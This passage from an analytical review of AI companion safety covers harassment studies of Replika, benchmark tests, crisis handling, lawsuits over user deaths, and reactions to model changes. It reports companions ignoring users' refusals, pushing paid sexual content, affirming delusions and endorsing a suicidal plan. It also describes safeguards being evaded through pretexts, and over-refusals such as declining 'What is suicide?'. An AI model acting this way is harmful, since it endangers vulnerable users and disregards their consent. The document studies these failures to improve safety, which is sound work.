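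The true rate could be higher or lower than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues found, since nobody knows how much more likely people were to post a harmful exchange than a harmless one. Some users may have been too embarrassed to share the worst exchanges. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour. In one popular challenge on the forum, users gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do.

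The figure also applies to old software. Replika began generating replies with GPT-2 in March 2020, had access to GPT-3 from June 2020 until about January 2021, and by August 2021 used its own version of GPT-2, tuned on user feedback. Companies have since replaced models of that generation with ones that follow a conversation much better.

### Sexual harassment in app reviews

Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University looked for complaints of sexual harassment by Replika in its Google Play Store reviews. They began with 154,315 reviews from September 2017 to October 2023, removed very short and very long ones, and kept 35,105 with a negative tone. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment, then read these and rejected 240. This left 800, or 2.3% of the negative reviews. They would have missed any complaint that GPT-3.5 overlooked.

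In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users said that Replika persisted after they objected. One wrote that it tried to have sex "after I said no several times". The 22% is a share of the complaints, although Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes it as a share of users.

Another 85 reviews (10.6%) described safety features that failed. Users downvoted sexual messages and kept getting them. One user had paid for a sibling companion and "selected the brother option so it wouldn't hit on me", but it still did. Choosing a girlfriend or boyfriend doesn't mean agreeing to everything it might do, and one user who had paid for a romantic partner complained that it "assaults" in role-play.

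In 93 reviews (11.6%), users connected the advances with attempts to sell a subscription. At the seventh message, one user's companion said it "missed" them and offered blurred lingerie pictures. As with unprompted notifications, someone must have built the feature that blurs a picture and charges for it, so these complaints are stronger evidence of a commercial decision than complaints about flirting alone.

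Some reviewers described severe distress. One reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after Replika said it would chase them. Others believed Replika when it claimed to be watching them through their phone's camera, which it almost certainly could not do. People with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews, and the researchers could not check the reviews against the chats.

A reporter's own test supports the reviews. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, Samantha Cole of Vice found that Replika flirted aggressively on the free version, where the default relationship is friendship. After she paid and made it her girlfriend, it also sent unprompted sexual pictures or messages.

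### Luka's response

Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims* reports that Replika did not respond to a request for comment on the Drexel study. Replika's website says users can "teach" the companion by downvoting replies and choosing a relationship style, and that the company screens harmful material out of its training data. According to another article in the AI Incident Database, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said earlier that the app was always meant as more of a therapeutic outlet.

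That account is hard to accept because Namvarpour and colleagues found Luka adverts from summer 2024 that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies. Telling users to teach the companion is also a weak answer to people who had already downvoted it and told it to stop. Matt Namvarpour told Live Science that moderating unsafe behaviour is "the developer's job".

Some reviewers blamed other users for teaching Replika to behave this way, and they may be partly right. If most of the people whose ratings train a shared model enjoy flirting, the model learns to flirt with everyone, including users who want it to act like a brother. But Luka chose to pool the ratings, and its decisions about features seem to have mattered too. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, and peaked that December at 2.97% of the month's reviews. They fell sharply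 after Luka restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. Press coverage rose and fell over the same period, so the timing alone can't prove that the features caused the complaints.

### Tests of newer models

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) tested ten models on the 13 behaviours from the Replika study. It used 1,300 situations, each with a fictional user, a companion suited to that user and a harmful behaviour to test. One model played the user and pushed the companion towards the harmful behaviour. The model under test played the companion and was not told what was being tested. Another model judged the conversation, and its verdicts closely matched those of human judges.

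On average, 9.8% of conversations were unsafe when the companion replied once, and 28.1% when it replied seven times. Seven replies offer more chances to fail, so the increase doesn't show that models behave worse as a conversation goes on. In the seven-reply conversations, about 5% became unsafe at the first reply, and about the same share first became unsafe at the sixth or seventh. A test of single replies would still miss most of the failures.

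A company's choice of model can greatly affect how often its companion is unsafe. Averaged over all the conversation lengths tested, GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 3.8% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 43.2%.

Liao and colleagues conclude that even the safest models remain weak on relational transgressions. Across the five safest, the four relational behaviours had an average failure rate of 9.54%, compared with 6.37% for the other nine behaviours. But infidelity accounts for nearly all of the difference. Its average rate was 18.57%, so the average for disregard, control and manipulation was:

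(4 × 9.54 − 18.57) / 3 ≈ 6.5%

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of the infidelity tests. A companion that admits to a crush on someone else can hurt a devoted user, but this is less alarming than ignoring a user's refusal.

These rates don't describe everyday use either, because the simulated users were trying to get harmful replies. Liao and colleagues also tested the models without any company's filters or full persona instructions. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, ran simulated conversations on the Replika app itself, so the company's filters and persona instructions were in place. Their nine fictional users include people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) summarises another study, which found that AI character platforms often give unsafe replies and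 that the replies vary with the character's demographics.

Accounts from real users suggest the old behaviours persist. Another participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said that her companion turned every topic sexual and repeatedly accused her of being unfaithful. In a lawsuit, Kentucky alleges that a Character.AI persona called a user a "whale" in 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the alleged behaviour after the company added safety measures. This suggests the measures helped, but a few attempts by one reporter could easily miss a rare failure.

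### Making a refusal count

The most important safeguard is to treat a refusal as binding. If a user turns down a sexual advance, the companion should drop the subject unless the user raises it again.

Role-play complicates this, because Lena's character may shout "Let me go!" many times while Lena is enjoying the story. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend a safeword, a word that doesn't belong in the story and always stops it. But a safeword protects only people who know about it. According to a copy of Vice's report in the AI Incident Database, L.C. Kent, a Replika user whom Vice interviewed, did not know that he could type a command to make the companion stop. He thought he was teaching it by saying openly that he was uncomfortable.

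Ordinary refusals should therefore work too. When the companion can't tell whether Lena or her character is objecting, it can break character and ask. An unnecessary question delays her by a few seconds, but continuing after a real refusal is what the reviewers complained about.

Consent settings let users state their limits in advance. These could include hard limits, which the companion must never cross, and soft limits, where it should be careful or ask first. The complaint about the flirtatious brother shows that a setting doesn't help unless the software enforces it. Adding "You are the user's brother" to the persona instructions makes flirting less likely but doesn't rule it out. A separate program could check each draft reply against the user's limits, which the company would need to store outside the conversation. Users can't foresee everything that will upset them, so they still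 need the right to stop an interaction.

A filter that reads the whole conversation could catch what users haven't listed. Liao and colleagues gave two existing filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, a list of the 13 behaviours, and both had an F1 score of zero on all four relational ones. The researchers then trained their own filter, CompanionGuard, on conversations from their tests, ending each one at the first harmful reply so that the filter would learn where the harm began. It scored 0.78 for control, 0.76 for infidelity, 0.46 for manipulation and only 0.24 for disregard. Disregard is probably hard to detect because it depends on context. A remark about Monday, for example, is harmless unless the user has just said something painful.

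CompanionGuard did less well on real companion conversations. On one set, its F1 score for telling safe replies from unsafe ones was 0.59, compared with 0.30 for the filter it was built from. Like the overreliance detectors, it would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. A company could reasonably use such a filter to make the companion draft another reply, but not to punish a user.

User reports can reveal problems that the company's tests missed, as the posts on r/replika did. But users can report a message only after receiving it, and a downvote doesn't show whether the reply was abusive or just dull. The company would learn much more from a separate button for "it ignored my refusal", if someone reads the reports.

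### The adult user's objection

Many adults want sexual or frightening role-play and resent companies that filter it out. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Character.AI user who complained on Reddit that the filter blocked "super mild behavior like cuddling or kissing". Another user used role-play to revisit situations that had triggered mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt. In New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, a woman in her fifties says Replika lets her "explore intimacy and romance in a safe space". Another woman, who says she was sexually abused, credits her companion with freeing her from a lifetime of toxic relationships.

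Filters can also stop people from getting help. Some Replika reviewers reported that the free version treated any mention of sex as premium content, which kept one of them from discussing a personal problem. Strict filters may also drive people to other chatbots. A user in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* became frustrated with Character.AI's filter and looked for chatbots that had none.

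This is a strong objection to blocking all intimacy, but not to enforcing consent. Kieserman and colleagues found that users complained of both too much sexual content and too little, so no single level of filtering will suit everyone. A companion could start as platonic, let adults choose what else they want, and stop when told to. Adults who want a companion to play a possessive gangster would lose very little under these rules.

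Without evidence that abusive role-play harms the adults who choose it, the case for forbidding it is much weaker than the case for making the companion obey a user's refusal. Some people would object that rehearsing abuse, even willingly, teaches users to accept it from a partner. Zhang and colleagues worry that abusive companions could damage people's ability to form healthy relationships, but they did not test this. Kieserman and colleagues point out that popular romantic fiction has long used similar power imbalances.

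## Responses to suicidal thoughts and delusions

Many people tell chatbots that they are thinking of ending their lives. OpenAI estimated in late 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or about 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes what clinicians usually do when a young person tells them about suicidal thoughts. They find out how severe the thoughts are and whether the danger is immediate. They connect anyone at high risk with emergency services, give details of crisis services, and encourage the patient to tell a parent or another trusted adult. They may also help the patient write a safety plan that lists warning signs, ways of coping, people who can help and ways to make the patient's surroundings safer.

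A chatbot can do only part of this. Suppose a user tells her companion, "I can't see a reason to be here any more." The companion should express sympathy and ask plainly whether she is thinking of killing herself. If she says yes, it should ask whether she is safe now and who is nearby. It should give her a crisis line that works where she lives, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain, and urge her to contact someone she trusts. It should not promise secrecy, agree that her situation is hopeless or tell her anything that could help her hurt herself.

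Even an exemplary chatbot reply might not reduce a user's suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Zuromski and colleagues note that dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured talking treatment, reduces suicidal thoughts in young people, but that the evidence for most other psychological treatments is weak. Human counsellors who work by text relieve distress in the short term, but it is unknown whether they reduce suicidal behaviour.

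### Why companions miss a crisis

Companions are instructed to continue a fiction, such as a fantasy romance, and a suicidal user's talk of dying can sound like part of it. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025) describes a test of ten chatbots in which a researcher posed as a depressed girl who planned to join her AI friends "in eternity". All ten responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three, including both companions in the test, supported this plan. One wrote that in eternity they could be together without pain.

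Sycophancy makes the problem worse. CBS News describes it as one cause of harmful answers to distressed teenagers. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which chatbots rated possible replies to suicidal patients. The chatbots approved of more replies than expert suicidologists did and consistently overrated those that sounded warm. If a user writes that his family would be better off without him, the reply "I understand why you feel that way" sounds warm but doesn't challenge the belief.

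Filters miss people who don't state their intention. For example, a user might mention that he has lost his job and then ask a factual question whose answer could help him end his life. A filter that looks for suicidal language would flag neither half of the message. In one study that Zuromski and colleagues review, chatbots responded inappropriately to messages of this kind at least 20% of the time. Users can also disguise their reason for asking after the chatbot has refused to answer. Researchers who posed as a 13-year-old often got an answer by adding that they were asking "for a presentation" or "for a friend".

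Safeguards also tend to weaken as a conversation goes on. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found they had improved at responding to explicit statements about suicide. But in longer conversations, they became distracted and missed warning signs scattered across several messages. A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the test took place before the company introduced important updates.

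The way companions generate text is probably part of the explanation. After 500 affectionate messages, another affectionate message is the most likely continuation, and the model's input may no longer include the message where the user first mentioned wanting to die.

### Four deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google. The most detailed official account of his case is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether her lawsuit could go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court repeated Garcia's account without deciding whether any of it was proven.

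According to that account, Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023 and mostly talked to personas based on *Game of Thrones* characters. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told a persona called Daenerys that he would come home to her. When he asked what she would say if he could come home right now, the persona urged him to. He died shortly afterwards.

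The quoted messages are the most reliable part of this account, because anyone with the chat records can check them. His mother's lawyers concluded that he was addicted, that the app caused his decline and that he thought Daenerys was real. According to the lawsuit, he wrote in a journal that he and the persona both became depressed when they were apart. This suggests that he thought it had feelings, but he could have believed that while knowing it was software.

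Setzer once told the persona that the world was cruel and made him feel meaningless, but that he would "keep living" and try to get back to her. The relationship may have given him a reason to stay alive at that moment. In the last conversation, "home" seems to have meant death to him, and nothing in the persona's reply shows that the model detected this meaning. A filter for words about suicide would have found none in that exchange.

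Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, had died three months earlier, in November 2023. Her family says that she confided her suicidal thoughts mainly to a Character.AI persona based on Hero, a character in the video game *Omori*. Other personas had sexually explicit conversations with her and often started them. Her case shows a weakness in checking each chat separately. The signs that a child is in trouble may be spread across several personas, and only the company can see them together.

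Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT, which is not a companion app, for help with schoolwork in September 2024. He began confiding in it that November and died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from telling his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody acted.

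OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, and that he got around the safeguards by pretending to invent a character. It has also acknowledged that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline at one point and discourage a boy from talking to his mother at another. If OpenAI's count is right, repeating a referral is not enough.

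The earliest of the four was a Belgian man in his thirties who died in 2023 after six weeks of conversation with a persona on the Chai app called Eliza, which is unrelated to Weizenbaum's program of the same name. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. According to his widow, who showed the chats to journalists, the persona encouraged his belief that he could give his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. Because his reason for dying was a delusion, a companion that went along with it was also encouraging suicide. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was adding helpful text beneath conversations on unsafe topics.

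### Did the chatbot cause the death?

The claim that a chatbot caused a death can draw on four premises:

1. Exposure: the person had the conversations, and had them at a time when they could have mattered.
2. Worsening: the conversations made the person more likely to attempt suicide.
3. Missed chance: the chatbot or the company had a warning, and a better response could have reduced the danger.
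4. Difference: without the worsening, or with the better response, the person would not have died when they did.

Not every accusation needs all four. Someone who says that a chatbot drove a person to suicide has to show exposure, worsening and difference. Someone who says that it failed to save a person has to show the missed chance, but not worsening. In public debate, people often switch between these accusations, although they require different evidence.

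Chat logs can usually establish what a user was exposed to. They can also show that a chatbot missed a chance to help, because they record what the user disclosed and how the chatbot answered. Raine's parents allege that he wrote of wanting his family to find signs of his plan and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep those signs hidden. If the logs confirm this, people without expert knowledge could see that ChatGPT had a better reply available.

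It is much harder to tell from a log whether a chatbot made a user's condition worse. If his messages grow darker between January and March, the chatbot may have deepened his despair, or he may have been reporting an illness that was getting worse anyway. A log doesn't record what happened at school or what he said to friends. The excerpts that the public sees are also chosen by lawyers or journalists on one side and by the company on the other.

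The hardest premise to establish is that the chatbot made a difference, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. OpenAI's statement that Raine had been suicidal for years is relevant, since he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But it does not refute the charge that ChatGPT made his suicidal thoughts worse, because a harmful reply is most likely to affect people who already have such thoughts. A chatbot can also be one cause among several.

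We cannot tell from cases alone whether chatbots increase suicide overall. Suppose a service has 20 million regular users, and 10 in every 100,000 people like them die by suicide each year. About 2,000 users would then die by suicide each year even if the service had no effect, and many would leave distressing chats behind. If the service raised the risk by a tenth, there would be about 2,200 deaths, and we couldn't tell from the chat logs which 200 were the extra ones. A benefit would be just as hard to detect. Detecting either effect would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use chatbots, and Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young users over time to measure this.

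If a persona encourages a suicidal boy to "come home" and he dies, a court may need to decide whether he would have died anyway. The reply needs fixing whatever caused his death, so the company doesn't have to wait for the court's answer.

### Users who say a companion helped

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known evidence that AI companions can help people with suicidal thoughts. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, thirty (3%) said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students surveyed were lonelier than typical student populations but still felt they had a good deal of social support.

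These 30 accounts deserve to be taken seriously. Someone awake at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and the short experiments on loneliness make it plausible that a chatbot can give immediate relief. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) suggests that chatbots may work indirectly, by easing loneliness and helping people manage their emotions.

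But suicidal thoughts often come and go, and the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway. It also missed any users who had died by suicide, and probably people who had left the app because they disliked it. Zuromski and colleagues overstate the finding when they describe it as users saying that Replika had prevented a suicide attempt, which is a stronger claim than that their suicidal thoughts had ended.

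Users have also reported harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These percentages are surprisingly high. Some respondents may have been thinking of a dark role-play or a clumsy reply that they took as encouragement, and nobody compared their answers with the chats. Still, these reports of harm deserve as much trust as the students' reports of benefit. It would be safer to treat both as signs that each outcome occurs, without inferring how often.

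### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can pose as people in distress to test chatbots' replies without putting anyone at risk. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between companions and general assistants. One researcher played three teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had experienced sexual assault and one with a drug or alcohol problem. He played each role with 15 companions and 10 general assistants, 75 conversations in all. Two paediatricians then rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot each one came from.

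| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | Companions | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific service | 11% | 73% |
| Got the top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Got the top rating for being easy to understand | 71% | 97% |

The result for empathy is the most surprising, because companions are supposed to be good at it. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that one chatbot told the teenager who had been assaulted, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention." The missing referrals therefore can't be excused on the grounds that companions offered warmth instead.

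Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small study. Only 25 of the conversations concerned suicidal thoughts, but Brewster and colleagues report similar ratings for all three problems. They did not compare the chatbots with clinicians, and companies have since replaced many of the models. Only 7 of the 15 companions had a published policy on self-harm, compared with all 10 assistants, so some of the gap may reflect how much attention the companies had given the problem.

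The test of ten chatbots that included the girl who spoke of eternity had a similar result. Its simulated teenagers made six harmful proposals, such as dropping out of school. The two companions endorsed 58% of these on average, compared with 25% for the eight chatbots acting as therapists. Two companions are too few to represent the industry.

Results also depend on what researchers count as a good reply. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test in which none of 29 chatbots gave an adequate response to a crisis. Zuromski and colleagues describe the same test more favourably. They report that most of the chatbots suggested emergency services, but often gave the wrong contact details, which would not help a user reach them.

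General assistants have problems too. In October 2026 Common Sense Media's research arm rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares replies before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers that August. Psychiatrists had chosen 201 test messages that called for a referral to a crisis line, a professional or another medical service. ChatGPT gave a referral in 77% of cases before the launch and 74% after. The share of replies that named a crisis line fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

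ChatGPT offered some form of help in response to messages about suicide and self-harm 88% of the time in both periods. The overall rating is therefore a poor measure of how it handles suicidal users, since it also reflects failings in privacy, schoolwork and other areas. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new mode did not necessarily cause the differences. OpenAI says that the testing does not reflect how its safeguards work. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), although that would give it more reason to be lenient than harsh.

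These tests all rate replies and do not track what happens to people afterwards. Chandra and colleagues asked adults with experience of mental health problems about times when a chatbot had affected them badly. In about half of 290 accounts, the experience interfered with daily life. The effects lasted a few weeks in 28% of cases and up to a year or more in 8%. The researchers deliberately recruited people who had had such experiences, so these figures show how long harm can last but not how common it is.

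### How delusions grow

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. A chatbot can reinforce one gradually, without any single reply that looks dangerous. Suppose that Martin, who has hardly slept for a week, tells his companion that a neighbour's porch light seems to be sending him signals:

1. The companion, which training has made agreeable, replies that the pattern does sound deliberate.
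2. That reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so it is now likelier to treat the signals as real.
3. Martin asks what the signals mean, and the model invents a meaning.
4. The software stores a note that the neighbour is signalling to him, and the companion asks about it the next day.
5. Martin takes the companion's agreement as a second opinion.

Mistaking agreement for evidence can have a large effect. Suppose Martin starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the signals are real, which is odds of 1 to 9. He also assumes that the companion is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. Each time it agrees, he should double the odds. After five agreements they are:

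(1/9) × 2⁵ ≈ 3.6

That is a probability of about 78%. But the companion would have agreed whether or not his belief was true, so its agreement was not evidence, and his probability should still be 10%. People with delusions don't calculate like this. The example only illustrates how much a little misplaced trust can strengthen a belief over a few evenings.

Some case reports describe chatbots affirming users' delusions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and himself. ChatGPT had reportedly affirmed his fear that she was plotting against him and told him that a restaurant receipt contained symbols linking her to a demon. Such reports can't show whether the chatbot started a delusion, strengthened it or merely recorded it.

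Some evidence goes beyond individual cases. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy and excitement) in a given week. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be ill whether or not they used it, so the estimate measures how many people are at risk, not how many ChatGPT has harmed.

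Tests show that chatbots still handle such users unevenly. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that when messages about psychosis called for a referral, ChatGPT named a crisis line 64% of the time before its teen mode launched and 32% afterward. One tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then claimed to be joking. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult. In another conversation, a tester listed more and more coincidences that seemed meaningful, and ChatGPT invited the tester to keep talking about them. Northeastern Global News' *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* likewise reports that chatbots have improved more on suicidal thoughts than on most other conditions.

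There is fairly good evidence that chatbots go along with delusions, but the evidence that they cause delusions in people who were well is still mostly anecdotal. A companion can avoid going along with a delusion without arguing. It could tell Martin that the experience sounds frightening, that it sees no sign that the light is meant for him, and that a week without sleep is a good reason to see a doctor today.

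### A crisis protocol

A crisis protocol is a set procedure for replying when a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm. It begins with detection, and false alarms are as much of a problem here as they are in detecting overreliance. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who express suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, a service with a million weekly users would have 1,500 who express such thoughts. The detector would find 1,350 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 other users, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

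A flag this unreliable can justify a question from the companion, but not a call to the police. Detection should also cover the user's whole chat history with every persona, since the warning signs may be spread across conversations. Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on detecting suicide risk in real time in the chatbots people actually use, so the 90% and 1% figures above are guesses.

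When the detector raises a flag, the companion should break character and stop the story completely, since a chatbot can state a limit and then ignore it. When the Youth AI Safety Institute asked ChatGPT to act out a scene in which a woman threatens to kill herself, it declined in one sentence and began the scene in the next. No study described here tests how dropping a persona affects a user in crisis. A sudden switch to official language might feel like being abandoned by a friend, so the companion should probably keep its warm tone when it breaks character.

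The companion should then ask whether the user is safe. After the teen mode launched, the share of ChatGPT's replies to messages calling for a referral that contained a question fell from almost all to 13%. Asking a question also makes a false alarm less harmful, because a novelist, for example, can explain that she is writing a scene. The companion should not accept that explanation, however, from someone who said an hour ago that he wanted to die.

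Companies have adopted referral more widely than any other step, but the evidence that it works is weak. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line, even though chatbots had recommended it, and some found the recommendation distressing. People may fear that a hospital will detain them or that their parents will find out. The companion could ask why the user is reluctant to call and respond to those concerns. It could also offer a "warm handoff", which connects the user to a human counsellor inside the chat. Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, which provides such counsellors, so they have a stake in this idea. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether warm handoffs improve outcomes.

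Unnecessary crisis referrals are also a problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that did not call for a crisis referral, and ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27 of them. Teenagers who see the same notice every day may stop reading it. Some chatbots have refused to answer the question "What is suicide?", which does not help a pupil writing an essay or a girl worried about her brother.

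Human reviewers could catch the software's mistakes, but they are expensive. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 11,335 flags in the example, the company would need about 24 full-time reviewers for every million users. A second model could reduce that number by discarding flags that are obviously mistaken. Review also exposes users' most private messages to strangers, and it helps only if the reviewers read them quickly and have the authority to act. If the flags in Raine's case were ignored, as alleged, detection without review did not help him.

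For children, the last step is to alert a parent. The Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts, linked each to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Older test accounts produced four alerts over several weeks, including one that came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another that came three days after it. OpenAI responded that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have ended before then. The Institute says some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It also found that some mental health apps for teenagers, by contrast, led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

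Alerting parents faster is not always safer. One of the Institute's fictional teenagers lives with an abusive father, and a message to him could endanger a real child in her position. Teenagers may also stop confiding in the app if they know it will tell their parents. Zuromski and colleagues list the fear that parents will be told among the things that keep suicidal young people from seeking help. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) reports a suggestion to let users enter the contact details of a relative they trust, which would avoid some of these problems. A girl who is afraid of her father could then name her aunt before there is an emergency.

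## When a companion is changed, shut down or sold

A company can change a companion, shut it down or sell it without asking the people attached to it. Suppose Ruth has talked to the same companion every evening for three years. Its replies depend on persona instructions, stored memories and a language model, and the company controls all three. If the company replaces the model, the companion may still bring up Ruth's divorce but stop teasing her about her cooking. If the company adds a filter, the companion may change the subject when she flirts. If the company goes bankrupt, another firm may buy the record of everything she has told the companion.

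This is different from losing an ordinary product. If Ruth's kettle broke, a refund or an identical kettle would make up for the loss, but a refund of her subscription would not bring back three years of private jokes, and a rival app would give her a different character.

Losing an AI companion also differs from losing a person. A friend who dies loses a future too, whereas there is no good evidence that a companion loses anything. A company can sometimes undo the loss by switching the old model back on. That may comfort Ruth, but it also means that somebody chose the loss, and she may spend months hoping the company will reverse its decision.

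### Replika in February 2023

In February 2023, after Italy's data protection regulator objected to minors' access to sexual content, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika worldwide without warning. The feature had been part of a subscription costing $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject", and users didn't know why or for how long. Some wrote on Reddit that they were in crisis, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companion, including the erotic role-play, but didn't give newer users that choice.

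In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied how much Replika meant to its users and how they reacted to the change. They first asked 101 users, recruited on Reddit, to rate eight relationships for support, satisfaction and closeness. On all three measures, users rated Replika above a close friend and below a close family member. But they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have been unusually isolated.

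Another 120 users imagined that Replika and various other things had ceased to exist, and rated how much they would mourn each one and how disappointed they would be, out of 100. The mourning ratings, based on statements such as "Life would have less meaning for me", averaged 74.8 for a pet, 64.0 for Replika, 54.7 for a favourite video game character and 46.6 for a favourite brand. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika (74.9) as by losing a favourite app, but they expected to mourn Replika more.

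The comparison places Replika somewhere between a product and a pet. It did not include a person, so it can't show that losing Replika resembles losing a partner. The users were also predicting how they would feel. Replika's chief executive helped recruit them through the company's official channels, which probably attracted enthusiasts.

For the third study, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika, and used software to classify their tone. Positive posts rose from about 24 a day before the change on 3 February to 60 a day afterwards, and negative posts rose from about 23 to 141. The share of posts that were negative rose by about 11 percentage points. It fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, and by 4 points around another Replika update in June 2023.

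This is better evidence of cause than most research on companions offers, because no user chose the date of the change and it affected everyone at once. It is less certain what users felt. Sadness was the most common emotion after the change, at about 43 posts a day, but there were also about 30 angry posts a day, and the difference could be due to chance. Someone who paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription and then lost a main feature can be furious without grieving. The researchers conclude that users mourned and that their mental health got worse, but public posts are only indirect evidence of either.

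### Why a small change can feel like a loss

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that users reacted this way because they no longer saw the companion as the same one. They cite research that found people put more weight on moral character and personality than on memory when judging whether someone, such as a relative with a brain disease, is still the same person. If users judge companions the same way, a new model with a different manner will not seem like the same companion, even if it keeps the name, face and stored memories. Adding a feature could do the same damage as removing one if the change makes the companion colder.

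In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 Reddit posts about Replika and more than 4,000 comments on them. Users described feeling betrayed or abandoned when new restrictions or faulty updates changed how their companion behaved.

### Soulmate and GPT-4o

Replika kept running after its update, but Soulmate, another companion app, closed in September 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, questioned 58 of its users for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to intense grief, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. The sample is too small to show what share of users grieve intensely when an app closes.

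The largest protest was over a model that OpenAI had not sold as a companion. In August 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would end developers' access to the model that February. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o.

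Many protesters had reasons other than grief for objecting to GPT-4o's removal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them (27%). Other users had spent months learning how to get good work out of the model, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Some objected on principle to a company choosing their tools for them. Only 93 posts (6%) expressed both attachment and dependence on the model for practical tasks.

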